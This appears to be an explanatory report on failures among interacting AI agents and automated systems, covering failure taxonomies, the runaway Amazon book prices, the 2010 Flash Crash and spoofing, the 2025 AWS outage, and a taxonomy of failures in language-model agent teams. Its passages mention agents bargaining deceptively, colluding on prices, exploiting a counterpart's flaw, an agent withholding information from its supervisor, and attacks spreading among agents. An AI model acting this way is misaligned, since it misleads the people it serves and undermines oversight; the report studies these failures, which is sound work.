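# Why interacting AI systems fail: errors and exploitable weaknesses versus conflict between goals

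## Errors, weaknesses and opposed aims: how failures between AI systems are explained

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. Today the word mostly means a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it, connected to software that lets it search the web, run code, send messages or buy things. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats until the task is complete.

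A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in 2026 and found that few had connected their agents on purpose. But two coworkers' agents can still interact through a shared calendar or codebase.

A system of interacting AI agents can fail even if every agent in it passed its own tests. One explanation is that an agent was at fault because it made a mistake, broke down in unfamiliar conditions, or had a weakness that somebody exploited. Another is that the agents all did their jobs well, but those jobs were incompatible.

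### One corridor, three stories

Two delivery robots meet in a hospital corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. They block it for a minute, and a nurse has to push one aside. Here are three accounts of what happened.

In the first case, the hospital owns both robots and has given them the same goal of minimizing total delay. Each stops to let the other pass. After a few seconds, each takes the other's stillness as a signal to go, both roll forward, and they stop nose to nose. Neither robot has a defect, and either order of passing would have been fine. This is miscoordination, a failure to act well together despite having the same goal.

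In the second, a hospital rule requires the robot heading for the wards to back into a recess in the wall. That robot's sensor reports solid wall where the recess is, so it stays put. This is an error, an action or output that fails the agent's own goal or instructions. Perhaps the sensor goes wrong only when low winter sun comes through the end window. Then the robot is brittle, meaning that it performs well in familiar conditions but fails badly in slightly different ones. Or perhaps a porter has noticed that a strip of reflective tape causes the same false reading, and he puts one up whenever he wants the corridor to himself. The flaw is then an exploitable weakness, one that another party can trigger on purpose to make a system act against its goal or its owner.

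In the third account, the robots belong to rival courier firms, and each firm has set its robot to arrive first. Both robots have perfect sensors and a correct model of each other, but neither backs up. This is goal-directed conflict, harm that results when agents competently pursue goals that cannot all be met.

In the third story, suppose backing up delays the robot that does it by ten seconds and the other not at all, while a jam delays each of them by sixty. The jam (60, 60) is then worse for both robots than either order of passing, (0, 10) or (10, 0). Those two outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, but the jam is not. According to bargaining theory, competent parties can still end up off the frontier because each holds out for the better deal without knowing how long the other will.

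Words like "goal" and "model of the other" are shorthand here for patterns in what a system does, and do not imply that it has an inner life.

### Sorting by what the agents are after

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by the agents' objectives and by what people want the system to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, published it in February 2025. When people want the agents to cooperate and they fail to, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same objective and conflict if their objectives differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete, for example in a market. The scheme leaves out cooperation failures between agents with completely opposed objectives, because one can gain only what the other loses and cooperation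 could not make both better off.

Their example of miscoordination is their own small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A second model described each traffic scene, and the two copies chose their actions. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows, as the researchers intended, that two agents can each follow a good convention and still block an emergency vehicle. The 77.5 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of how often real vehicles would get stuck, because the researchers had largely built the clash into the experiment.

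Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents with partly different objectives, which includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared lake. The definition does not require the agents to be competent, so it is wider than goal-directed conflict as defined above. The difference matters for one of their main examples, GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. The survival rate alone does not show whether greed or miscalculation was the cause, because a model that cannot work out the sustainable catch would empty the lake even without rivals. Reid and colleagues class the same benchmark under failures of incentive, but add that an agent may simply overlook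 sustainability unless its instructions mention it, which sounds much more like an error.

The standard example of collusion is German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after adoption. Hammond and colleagues give the increase as 28 per cent where two stations competed, while Reid and colleagues give roughly 36 per cent for markets of two or three. The programs had no channel for communicating with each other. From the owners' point of view nothing failed, but drivers bore the cost.

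Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can cause these three failure modes largely regardless of the agents' objectives. They say the list is incomplete and that some of the factors overlap. The corridor examples below are added for illustration and are not theirs.

| Risk factor | What it means | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Only one robot has the information that its load is urgent |
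| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | One wrong map update reaches every robot in the building |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of buyers and developers, favour harmful traits | Hospitals keep buying the model that never yields |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | Each robot waits longer after every jam, so the other does too |
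| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves to harmful ones | Neither robot can guarantee that it will yield next time |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Robots that only follow the one ahead form a convoy that shuts everyone else out |
| Multi-agent security | Many connected agents open new routes for attack | One forged "wing closed" message halts the fleet |

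Most of these dynamics had not yet appeared in practice when the taxonomy came out, as Lewis Hammond acknowledged in the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement, *New Report*.

The faulty sensor and the porter's tape belong in the table, among the risk factors. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that many dangers come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities" rather than from agents competently pursuing objectives, and they leave all such dangers to their discussion of mechanisms. They put spreading errors and shared blind spots under network effects, unfamiliar conditions under destabilising dynamics, and attacks under security, where they say the agents' objectives may hardly matter.

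As a result, some of the thirteen case studies in their table are marked only under risk factors, and not as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. These include the stock-market Flash Crash of 2010, the spread of falsehoods through chains of AI rewriting and the self-spreading attacks on language-model agents. That choice is reasonable for people mainly interested in cooperation, and it does not imply that errors are minor. But anyone who takes the three failure modes for a full list of what can go wrong will miss a large part of it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, uses the same arrangement, with security vulnerabilities among the contributing factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, cites the same seven factors but lists cascades, in which one agent's error spreads through connected agents,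 as a separate entry beside coordination failures.

### Sorting by who is in charge

The Australian study of August 2026 cuts the field along another line. Reid and colleagues ask how much common governance any two interacting agents can count on, and distinguish three tiers:

- Under singular governance one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
- Under federated governance several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. A marketplace is the obvious case.
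- In open environments agents meet strangers over public infrastructure, with no central authority. The study's advice there is to treat any counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems at first.

Higher tiers add new kinds of failure between agents. When all the agents have one owner, there are two groups of failures. Miscoordination covers garbled handovers between agents, and propagation covers whatever spreads along the links between them, such as a wrong answer, a false consensus or somebody's private data. Two more groups first appear at the federated tier. One covers failures of strategy and incentive, which include deceptive bargaining, the overuse of shared resources and collusion on prices. The other covers harm that arises through the shared environment itself, as when many agents react to the same signal at once. The earlier failures carry over to the higher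 tiers and mostly get worse, because no owner can see the whole chain.

Reid and colleagues therefore treat a cascade of errors as a failure mode in its own right, while Hammond and colleagues treat error propagation as one instance of a risk factor. Reid and colleagues use "risk factor" differently, to mean a condition of the deployment, such as all agents running on the same underlying model, that can last for years without any failure. Their scheme gives errors more prominence, and it is practical because a manager usually knows who owns the agents but often does not know what the agents are in effect optimising.

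Ownership is only a rough guide to whether agents share aims, though. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, dealt solely with agents under one organisation and listed six failure modes. Five concern unreliability: cascades, failed communication, shared vulnerabilities, conformity, and wrong assumptions about what other agents know. The sixth is mixed motives, where agents pursuing individually rational objectives do badly as a group, "even under unified governance". The 2026 study gives an example, although in its chapter on several owners. One organisation gives its team of agents a fixed daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent makes calls freely for its own task, the allowance runs out well before the reset, and every task stalls. Separate owners can also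 share an aim, as when banks with separate systems pool what they know to catch the same fraudsters.

Reid and colleagues also wrote in their 2025 study that most risk to organisations at the time came from agents that were not capable enough, and little from capable deception. They gave this as a reason for their choice of scope and offered no count of incidents. The judgement also dates from July 2025 and concerns agents inside a single organisation, where one would expect conflict to be rarest.

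### Two questions for any failure

Neither taxonomy includes a way to determine which explanation fits a particular incident. This report therefore applies two questions of its own to the cases that follow: would the failure have occurred without any error or weakness, and would it have occurred if all agents had shared one goal?

Each explanation can be tested with a thought experiment or, where practical, a real rerun. The first test is to repair every fault, leave the goals unchanged, and see whether the harm remains. The second is to restore the faults, give every agent the same goal, and check for the harm again.

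| Without any error or weakness | With one shared goal | What the failure needed | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Failure | An error or weakness | The sensor reports a wall that is not there |
| Failure | No failure | Opposed goals | Each rival firm has set its robot to arrive first |
| No failure | No failure | Both together | The firms have agreed to take turns, but one robot flashes its lamp at the other's bad sensor and strands it |
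| Failure | Failure | Neither one | Both robots wait, then both go |

The third row covers more cases than it appears to. An exploitable weakness causes harm when someone exploits it, so when the exploiter is one of the agents, the failure requires both a flaw in one agent and an opposed aim in another. Reid and colleagues describe this in bargaining, where an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. If the exploiter is a human outsider like the porter, the case falls into the first row, because giving the robots a common goal does nothing about his tape.

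The fourth row holds failures in which every part followed its rule. It includes the American and Indian drivers and probably a case that Reid and colleagues imagine, in which many households let agents choose their electricity supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads it to raise the price, and the agents all move to the next supplier, where the same thing happens. No agent has misread anything. The agents might well have moved together even if they had all aimed for the lowest total bill for everyone but had no way to confer. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that many individually reasonable actions produce together, with no decisive step for an investigator to find.

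The test is weak where it is unclear what counts as an error, as with a wrong guess. This report counts a wrong guess as an error if the agent ignored a clear signal, but not if it had nothing to go on. By that standard, much of what Reid and colleagues call miscoordination is error, since they include senders that pass on false information and receivers that misread correct information. The engineer who sent out two robots with no rule for which goes first may also have made a mistake, but the test covers only the agents.

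The phrase "all agents" also excludes everyone who is not an agent, such as the drivers who buy petrol. Petrol stations with a single shared goal would charge drivers just as much, so collusion falls in the fourth row even though it plainly serves somebody's interests.

Changing one cause at a time can mislead when either cause is enough to produce the failure. If the sensor is bad and the firms are also rivals, the robots will still block each other out of rivalry after the sensor is repaired, and the phantom wall will still hold one of them in place if they are given one goal instead. The jam persists either way, so neither cause seems to matter. The solution is to make both changes at once and see whether the jam clears. In long incidents, the questions need to be asked at every step, since a flaw may explain one step and a goal the next. One example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's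 agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the diagnosis changes

The remedies for error are mostly checking and isolation. Reid and colleagues illustrate checking with a contractor who asks an office chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying from head office, and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form instead, the booking agent would have found the departure field empty and asked. Isolation limits what a mistake can affect, by giving an agent few permissions or by saving earlier states that the system can return to.

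These measures do little against an agent with a reason to mislead. A seller's agent can fill in every field of the form with false information in the correct format. It helps more to change the agents' incentives, or what they can credibly tell and promise one another. Reid and colleagues list quotas and prices for shared resources, cryptographic proofs that a buyer has sufficient funds without revealing the balance, and binding commitments that software enforces. They have little faith in voluntary restraint, because an organisation that tells its agents to use less of a shared resource soon loses out to those that do not. A conflict between owners therefore needs an agreement that binds them all, whereas the owner of a faulty agent can often repair it alone.

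A remedy that works for one kind of failure can do nothing for another, and communication is the clearest example. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with identical preferences can coordinate by having one announce its move and the rest follow, because nobody gains by lying or deviating. If the agents are rivals, an announcement that one will go first is only a bargaining move, which the others may not accept.

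Some remedies may conflict. Both groups recommend a mix of underlying models to guard against errors that many agents make together. But Hammond and colleagues also discuss an argument from decision theory that near-identical agents have a particular reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. If one cooperates, the other probably will too. This argument is still mostly theoretical, but if it holds in practice, diversity meant to reduce shared mistakes would also remove one reason for agents to cooperate.

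Developers are making agents more capable anyway, and Hammond and colleagues expect this to reduce miscoordination as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They warn that general progress may make conflict and collusion worse, because these failures come from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Sharper sensors would clear the hospital corridor in the second story, but in the third they would only let the robots detect each other sooner.

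## Runaway prices, the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2025 AWS outage

Automated systems were interfering with each other long before language models could book a trip or run code. The three failures in this section involved pricing rules for a book, trading programs in a futures market, and maintenance software at a cloud-computing company. None of these systems was AI in today's sense. Most followed fixed rules that people had written in advance, and none could discuss a problem with another system. Because the systems were simple, readers can follow each failure step by step without guessing at a program's goals.

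### The book that cost $23,698,655.93

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper of which was $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes what Eisen saw as he kept reloading the page.

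Two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used software to set their price based on the other's. Once a day, profnath's software set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to make profnath's the cheapest new copy. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

If bordeebook charges P, profnath sets its price at 0.9983P, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983P, or about 1.2684P. Each daily round therefore raises the price by nearly 27 per cent. Realistic starting prices are $106.23 and $134.97, which Eisen saw after the episode ended.

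| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $106.23 | $134.97 |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.16 |
| 3 | $216.79 | $275.45 |
| 4 | $274.98 | $349.39 |
| 5 | $348.80 | $443.18 |

After n rounds, bordeebook's price is $134.97 × 1.2684ⁿ. It doubles about every three days, passes a million dollars in round 38 and reaches its peak after about 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks. The formula closely fits Eisen's records. Bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching, and calculating eight more rounds from that price gives a figure within $50 of the 18 April peak.

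If one seller sets its price at a times its rival's and the other sets its price at b times its rival's, each round of repricing multiplies both prices by ab. Prices run away when ab is greater than 1, stay constant when it equals 1, and fall towards zero when it is less than 1. To cancel out the markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook's price by more than 21 per cent, far more than a seller needs to look cheapest.

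Neither rule is dangerous alone. If profnath's program competes only with a person who keeps a price at $100, it sets its price at $99.83 and leaves it there. In the same situation, bordeebook's program settles at $127.06. Testing either program against sellers like that would have shown no problem.

Profnath had an obvious reason to charge slightly less than bordeebook, but Eisen could only guess why bordeebook charged more. He thought bordeebook probably did not have the book. Its long record of good customer ratings might attract an order despite the higher price, and the markup would pay for buying a copy elsewhere to fill that order.

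According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, profnath eventually noticed. Its price fell to $106.23 on 19 April, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Bordeebook's markup was the same as before, so the spiral could have started again if profnath had gone back to its old pricing rule.

The prices probably would not have run away without some error or weakness. Both programs followed their instructions exactly, but their owners presumably wanted to sell a book, and neither program had a ceiling to limit the price to what someone might pay. The rules were brittle, since they worked against ordinary sellers but failed against each other. They may also have been exploitable. Anyone could predict the two sellers' prices to five digits, and Eisen and his friends started thinking about how to use that.

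It is harder to ask what a shared goal would have changed, because a rule like "multiply by 1.270589" contains no goal to replace. If one company had run both shops with these two rules, the price would have climbed in the same way. Rivalry explains why profnath undercut, but undercutting pushes prices down. Two competent rivals would have ended up much closer to $35 than to $23 million.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

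On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by roughly 1,000 points during the day, which was its largest one-day decline at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*.

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gave the official account in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of trading records from May 6 and the three days before. The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of the paper.

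Both trace the start of the trouble to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a kind of insurance, because the sale makes money when share prices fall.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly names the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

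On most days that is a reasonable way to sell a lot without disturbing the market, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try to hold almost nothing for long. They bought contracts from the fund's program and soon resold them, often to one another. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this "hot potato" volume. It raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the fund's program sold faster.

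This is a feedback loop like the booksellers', but it can do damage even if sales stop growing. Suppose everyone else trades B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program's sales settle at S contracts a minute, then S = 0.09 × (B + mS), which gives S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m). With no resales, m is 1 and the program sells about 10 per cent of B. It sells 16 per cent if m is 5 and 90 per cent if m is 10. If m is above about 11, sales keep growing. These values of m are hypothetical.

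In the actual crash, the 9 per cent rule sold much faster than it would have at the previous days' trading pace. Over the three previous days, an average of 98.67 contracts changed hands every second, or about 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the rule would have needed about 140 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. It took about 20, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Hot-potato trading may not explain the whole difference, since the day was busy anyway.

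During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors building up theirs bought, which was more than the middlemen could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and found 16 high-frequency traders, who accounted for about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower middlemen never held more than 1,500.

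Traders who bought cheap E-minis while selling shares or share funds filled most of that gap, and their selling carried the fall into the stock market. Shortly before the bottom, the high-frequency traders also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

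At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of orders would push the price more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Trading then resumed with an auction like the one that opens each day. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini's price was nearly back where it had started.

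The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold most of the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while the market was recovering, so the size of the order cannot fully explain the crash.

The pause also covered only the E-mini market, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

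### The argument over the cause

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the CFTC, wrote when the findings came out that there was "no one culprit". Chilton (2010), *Crash Cart*, cites bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon, as well as the large order.

Nanex, a market-data firm, doubted the role of the order itself. It argued that the fund's program never sold by accepting a waiting offer to buy, which would mean the program could not have directly used up those offers. Kirilenko and colleagues countered with a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do accept waiting offers.

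High-frequency traders are the other obvious suspects. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that the traders had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The abstract of the final version makes the narrower claim that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

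Despite that finding, high-frequency traders may have made the crash worse. On the days before it, they made 34 per cent of all sales that took up a waiting offer to buy, but 55 per cent of such sales in the last 100 contracts before each price drop. They were very good at selling just before a fall. In an ordinary market this costs slower traders a little money, but when buyers are scarce it uses up some of the last offers to buy. The high-frequency programs could therefore have worsened the crash without malfunctioning. The statistics fit that reading, although Kirilenko and colleagues say that their comparison of holdings and prices cannot establish causes.

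In April 2015 the authorities arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others react to false supply or demand.

The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how one of Sarao's programs placed about five sell orders at once, usually at least two price steps above the best price on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, typically in under half a second, so that buyers were unlikely to reach them. On 6 May 2010 he switched the program on about 14 times, generating about 85 orders. While it ran, these orders made up on average more than 20 per cent of the sell side of the order book.

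In his plea agreement, Sarao admitted spoofing "extensively" on 6 May, but the statement of facts does not attribute the crash to him, and the spoofing count concerns a day in March 2014. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), a Reuters story, went further, reporting that he pleaded guilty to charges that he had contributed to the crash. Officials still maintained that his orders had helped start the crash, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported when a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

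A fake order that never executes doesn't fill any buyer's order, so it can affect the market only through the people and programs that respond to it. This makes Sarao's contribution to the crash plausible but very hard to measure. He had also run the same program on 4 and 5 May, and the market did not crash on either day.

The fund's program had an obvious weakness because it ignored price, and the programs that reacted to Sarao's orders had an exploitable one. Fixing both would presumably have made the fall milder but might not have prevented it. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden surge of selling causes a crash even without bad news. In that model, standing ready to buy is costly, so middlemen keep too little capacity for a rare surge, even though each is acting sensibly.

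The question about a shared goal is hard to apply to a market, where people trade because they want different things. But if everyone had aimed for orderly prices, the high-frequency traders might have held their contracts for longer, and Sarao would have had no reason to spoof. The crash therefore probably needed both a weakness and opposed interests. However, the traders had been just as much rivals the day before, so rivalry does not explain why the market crashed that afternoon. The selling rule and the shortage of buyers explain more.

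### An outage without a rival

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services failed in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to an interaction between programs that had the same owner and the same job.

DynamoDB is a database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a computer looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. AWS constantly changes these addresses as machines are added and removed. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plan into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

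Two of those copies collided shortly before midnight Pacific time. Call them A and B.

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and it was. A then began updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B picked up one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. B started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
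4. A finally reached the main address record for the region and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. That emptied the address record, and DynamoDB became unreachable by name.

Engineers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so people had to repair the system by hand. They restored the record at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

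Without the race condition, the collision would have been harmless. A shared goal would not have helped, because the Enactors already had one. The failure was an error, although neither Enactor would have made it alone. A's check could go out of date only because B was changing the same record.

Most of the outage came after AWS had repaired DynamoDB. AWS's virtual servers run on physical machines, and a management program checks in with each machine every few minutes to renew what AWS calls a lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while it was down. A machine without a lease could not take on new virtual servers, although those already running kept running.

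When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue, creating another feedback loop that could not clear itself. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the management computers, and they had restored the leases by 5:28.

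A backlog of network settings then left new virtual servers without working connections when they started. AWS's load balancers spread traffic over many machines, and the system that checks their health put some of these servers into use before their connections worked. Checks then failed on healthy equipment, which the system repeatedly removed and brought back when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checking, and an automatic response to the failed checks took more healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched that response off at 9:36 a.m., which brought the capacity back.

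AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the address record was repaired. Some clusters of Redshift, its data-warehouse service, took until the following morning to recover. The messaging app Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

A small failure during the AWS outage locked legitimate customers out of the support site when they wanted to report problems. The site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass an account system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, so the site didn't bypass it. A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, which is also a problem when language models pass errors to one another.

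### Tight coupling

Problems cascaded through both the market, where traders were rivals, and AWS, where programs served a single purpose. In both systems, the parts depended closely on each other.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties of such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows quickly from another, leaving little time or room to stop a problem. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if its staff are careful, which is why he called such accidents normal. He also warned that safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways to fail.

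The booksellers' loop was loosely coupled by this standard. Each round took a day, and no other system depended on the price. A person had weeks to notice the loop and could end it by changing one number. In the E-mini market, by contrast, the price collapsed and arbitrage spread the fall to shares within 13 minutes.

The AWS outage supports Perrow's warning about safety devices. The company ran several Enactors for reliability, and the collision could not have happened with only one. The automatic response to failed health checks was supposed to protect customers from broken equipment, but it removed working equipment. But the exchange's pause in 2010 was also an automatic safety device, and it appears to have done what its designers intended.

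Perrow's argument concerns the whole class of accidents, so it can hold even if the AWS accident was avoidable. AWS found a specific defect and promised to fix it, but fixing one defect leaves the dependence in place. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the eastern United States that also affected other services. Kirilenko and colleagues note that sudden disruption also struck the market for US government bonds in October 2014. These few accidents cannot show how often tightly coupled systems fail, because reports like these don't cover the days when the systems work.

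Dependence can also be hard to see in advance. The outage revived a debate among engineers, which InfoQ (2025) summarised, about whether customers should spread their systems over several regions. Customers who had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates between regions lagged. But for about an hour and a half, Redshift users in every region could not run queries with a common type of login, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

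AWS responded by addressing the error and loosening the coupling between its systems. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and slow down incoming work when queues grow long. Engineers can use limits like these without knowing whether the programs involved are rivals or partners, but the limits can also block requests that the system could handle. While engineers were holding back requests to let the virtual-server system recover, many customers who asked for a new server got an error message, even though the system could start new servers again.

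## Language-model teams that share a goal and still fail

The AWS programs had one owner and one job, but they could not discuss what they were doing. Teams of language-model agents also have one owner and a common task, and they still fail often, even though they can ask questions, object and correct each other in ordinary English.

To build a team, a developer usually runs several copies of a language model and gives each copy instructions that define its role. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the roles include a chief executive, a programmer and a tester. The developer also decides which copies can message each other. Many teams have a coordinator, which splits the task and assigns the parts, and a checker, which reviews the work before the team delivers it.

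Each agent works only from its context, the text its model receives as input. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a team as a set of models, a set of connections between them and a set of role instructions. At each step, an agent's output depends on its instructions, its own earlier outputs and the messages it has received. A fact that one agent discovers cannot affect another agent's work until it arrives in a message or a shared file, whereas an agent working alone has everything it has read in one place.

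### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known collection of such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper collects 1,642 traces, full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. The traces come from seven frameworks (software packages for running agent teams) and cover work such as programming, mathematics and operating everyday apps.

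Six experts studied 150 traces without a fixed list of failures. They noted what went wrong in each, grouped similar notes, and arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories. They call this the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). To check that the definitions were clear, several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the wording.

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. If they agree on a share p of the labels, and would agree on a share c by chance, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). For example, annotators who agree 95 per cent of the time when chance would give 60 per cent have a kappa of about 0.88.

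People could not read all 1,642 traces this closely, so OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full collection. Its labels agreed well with those of the human experts (kappa = 0.77), but the shares below may still contain errors.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
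| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing track of the earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
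| Task verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |

Each category's percentage is the sum of the percentages for the modes under it. These figures describe the failures that the labeller found, and one trace can contain several, so they do not give the probability that a team will fail in a particular way.

The shares have also changed since an earlier version of the paper, which was based on a little over 200 traces and gave 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent for the three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures. The order of the categories stayed the same, but the middle one fell by more than four percentage points. The exact shares probably depend a good deal on the frameworks and tasks in the collection.

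### The login that nobody corrected

One of the traces comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which researchers test agents. A supervisor agent coordinated the others, each of which operated one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to look up contact information and log in with an email address as the username.

The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor. It tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. The supervisor did not ask what the app required, so the attempts kept failing until the whole task failed.

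One sentence from either agent would probably have saved the task. Both agents were working for the same user, and the phone agent gained nothing by staying silent. The failure required an error but no conflict between goals. The phone agent acted against a clear signal in the documentation.

The case is not typical, since withholding information accounts for less than 1 per cent of the failures in the collection. The most common failure in the same category is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent.

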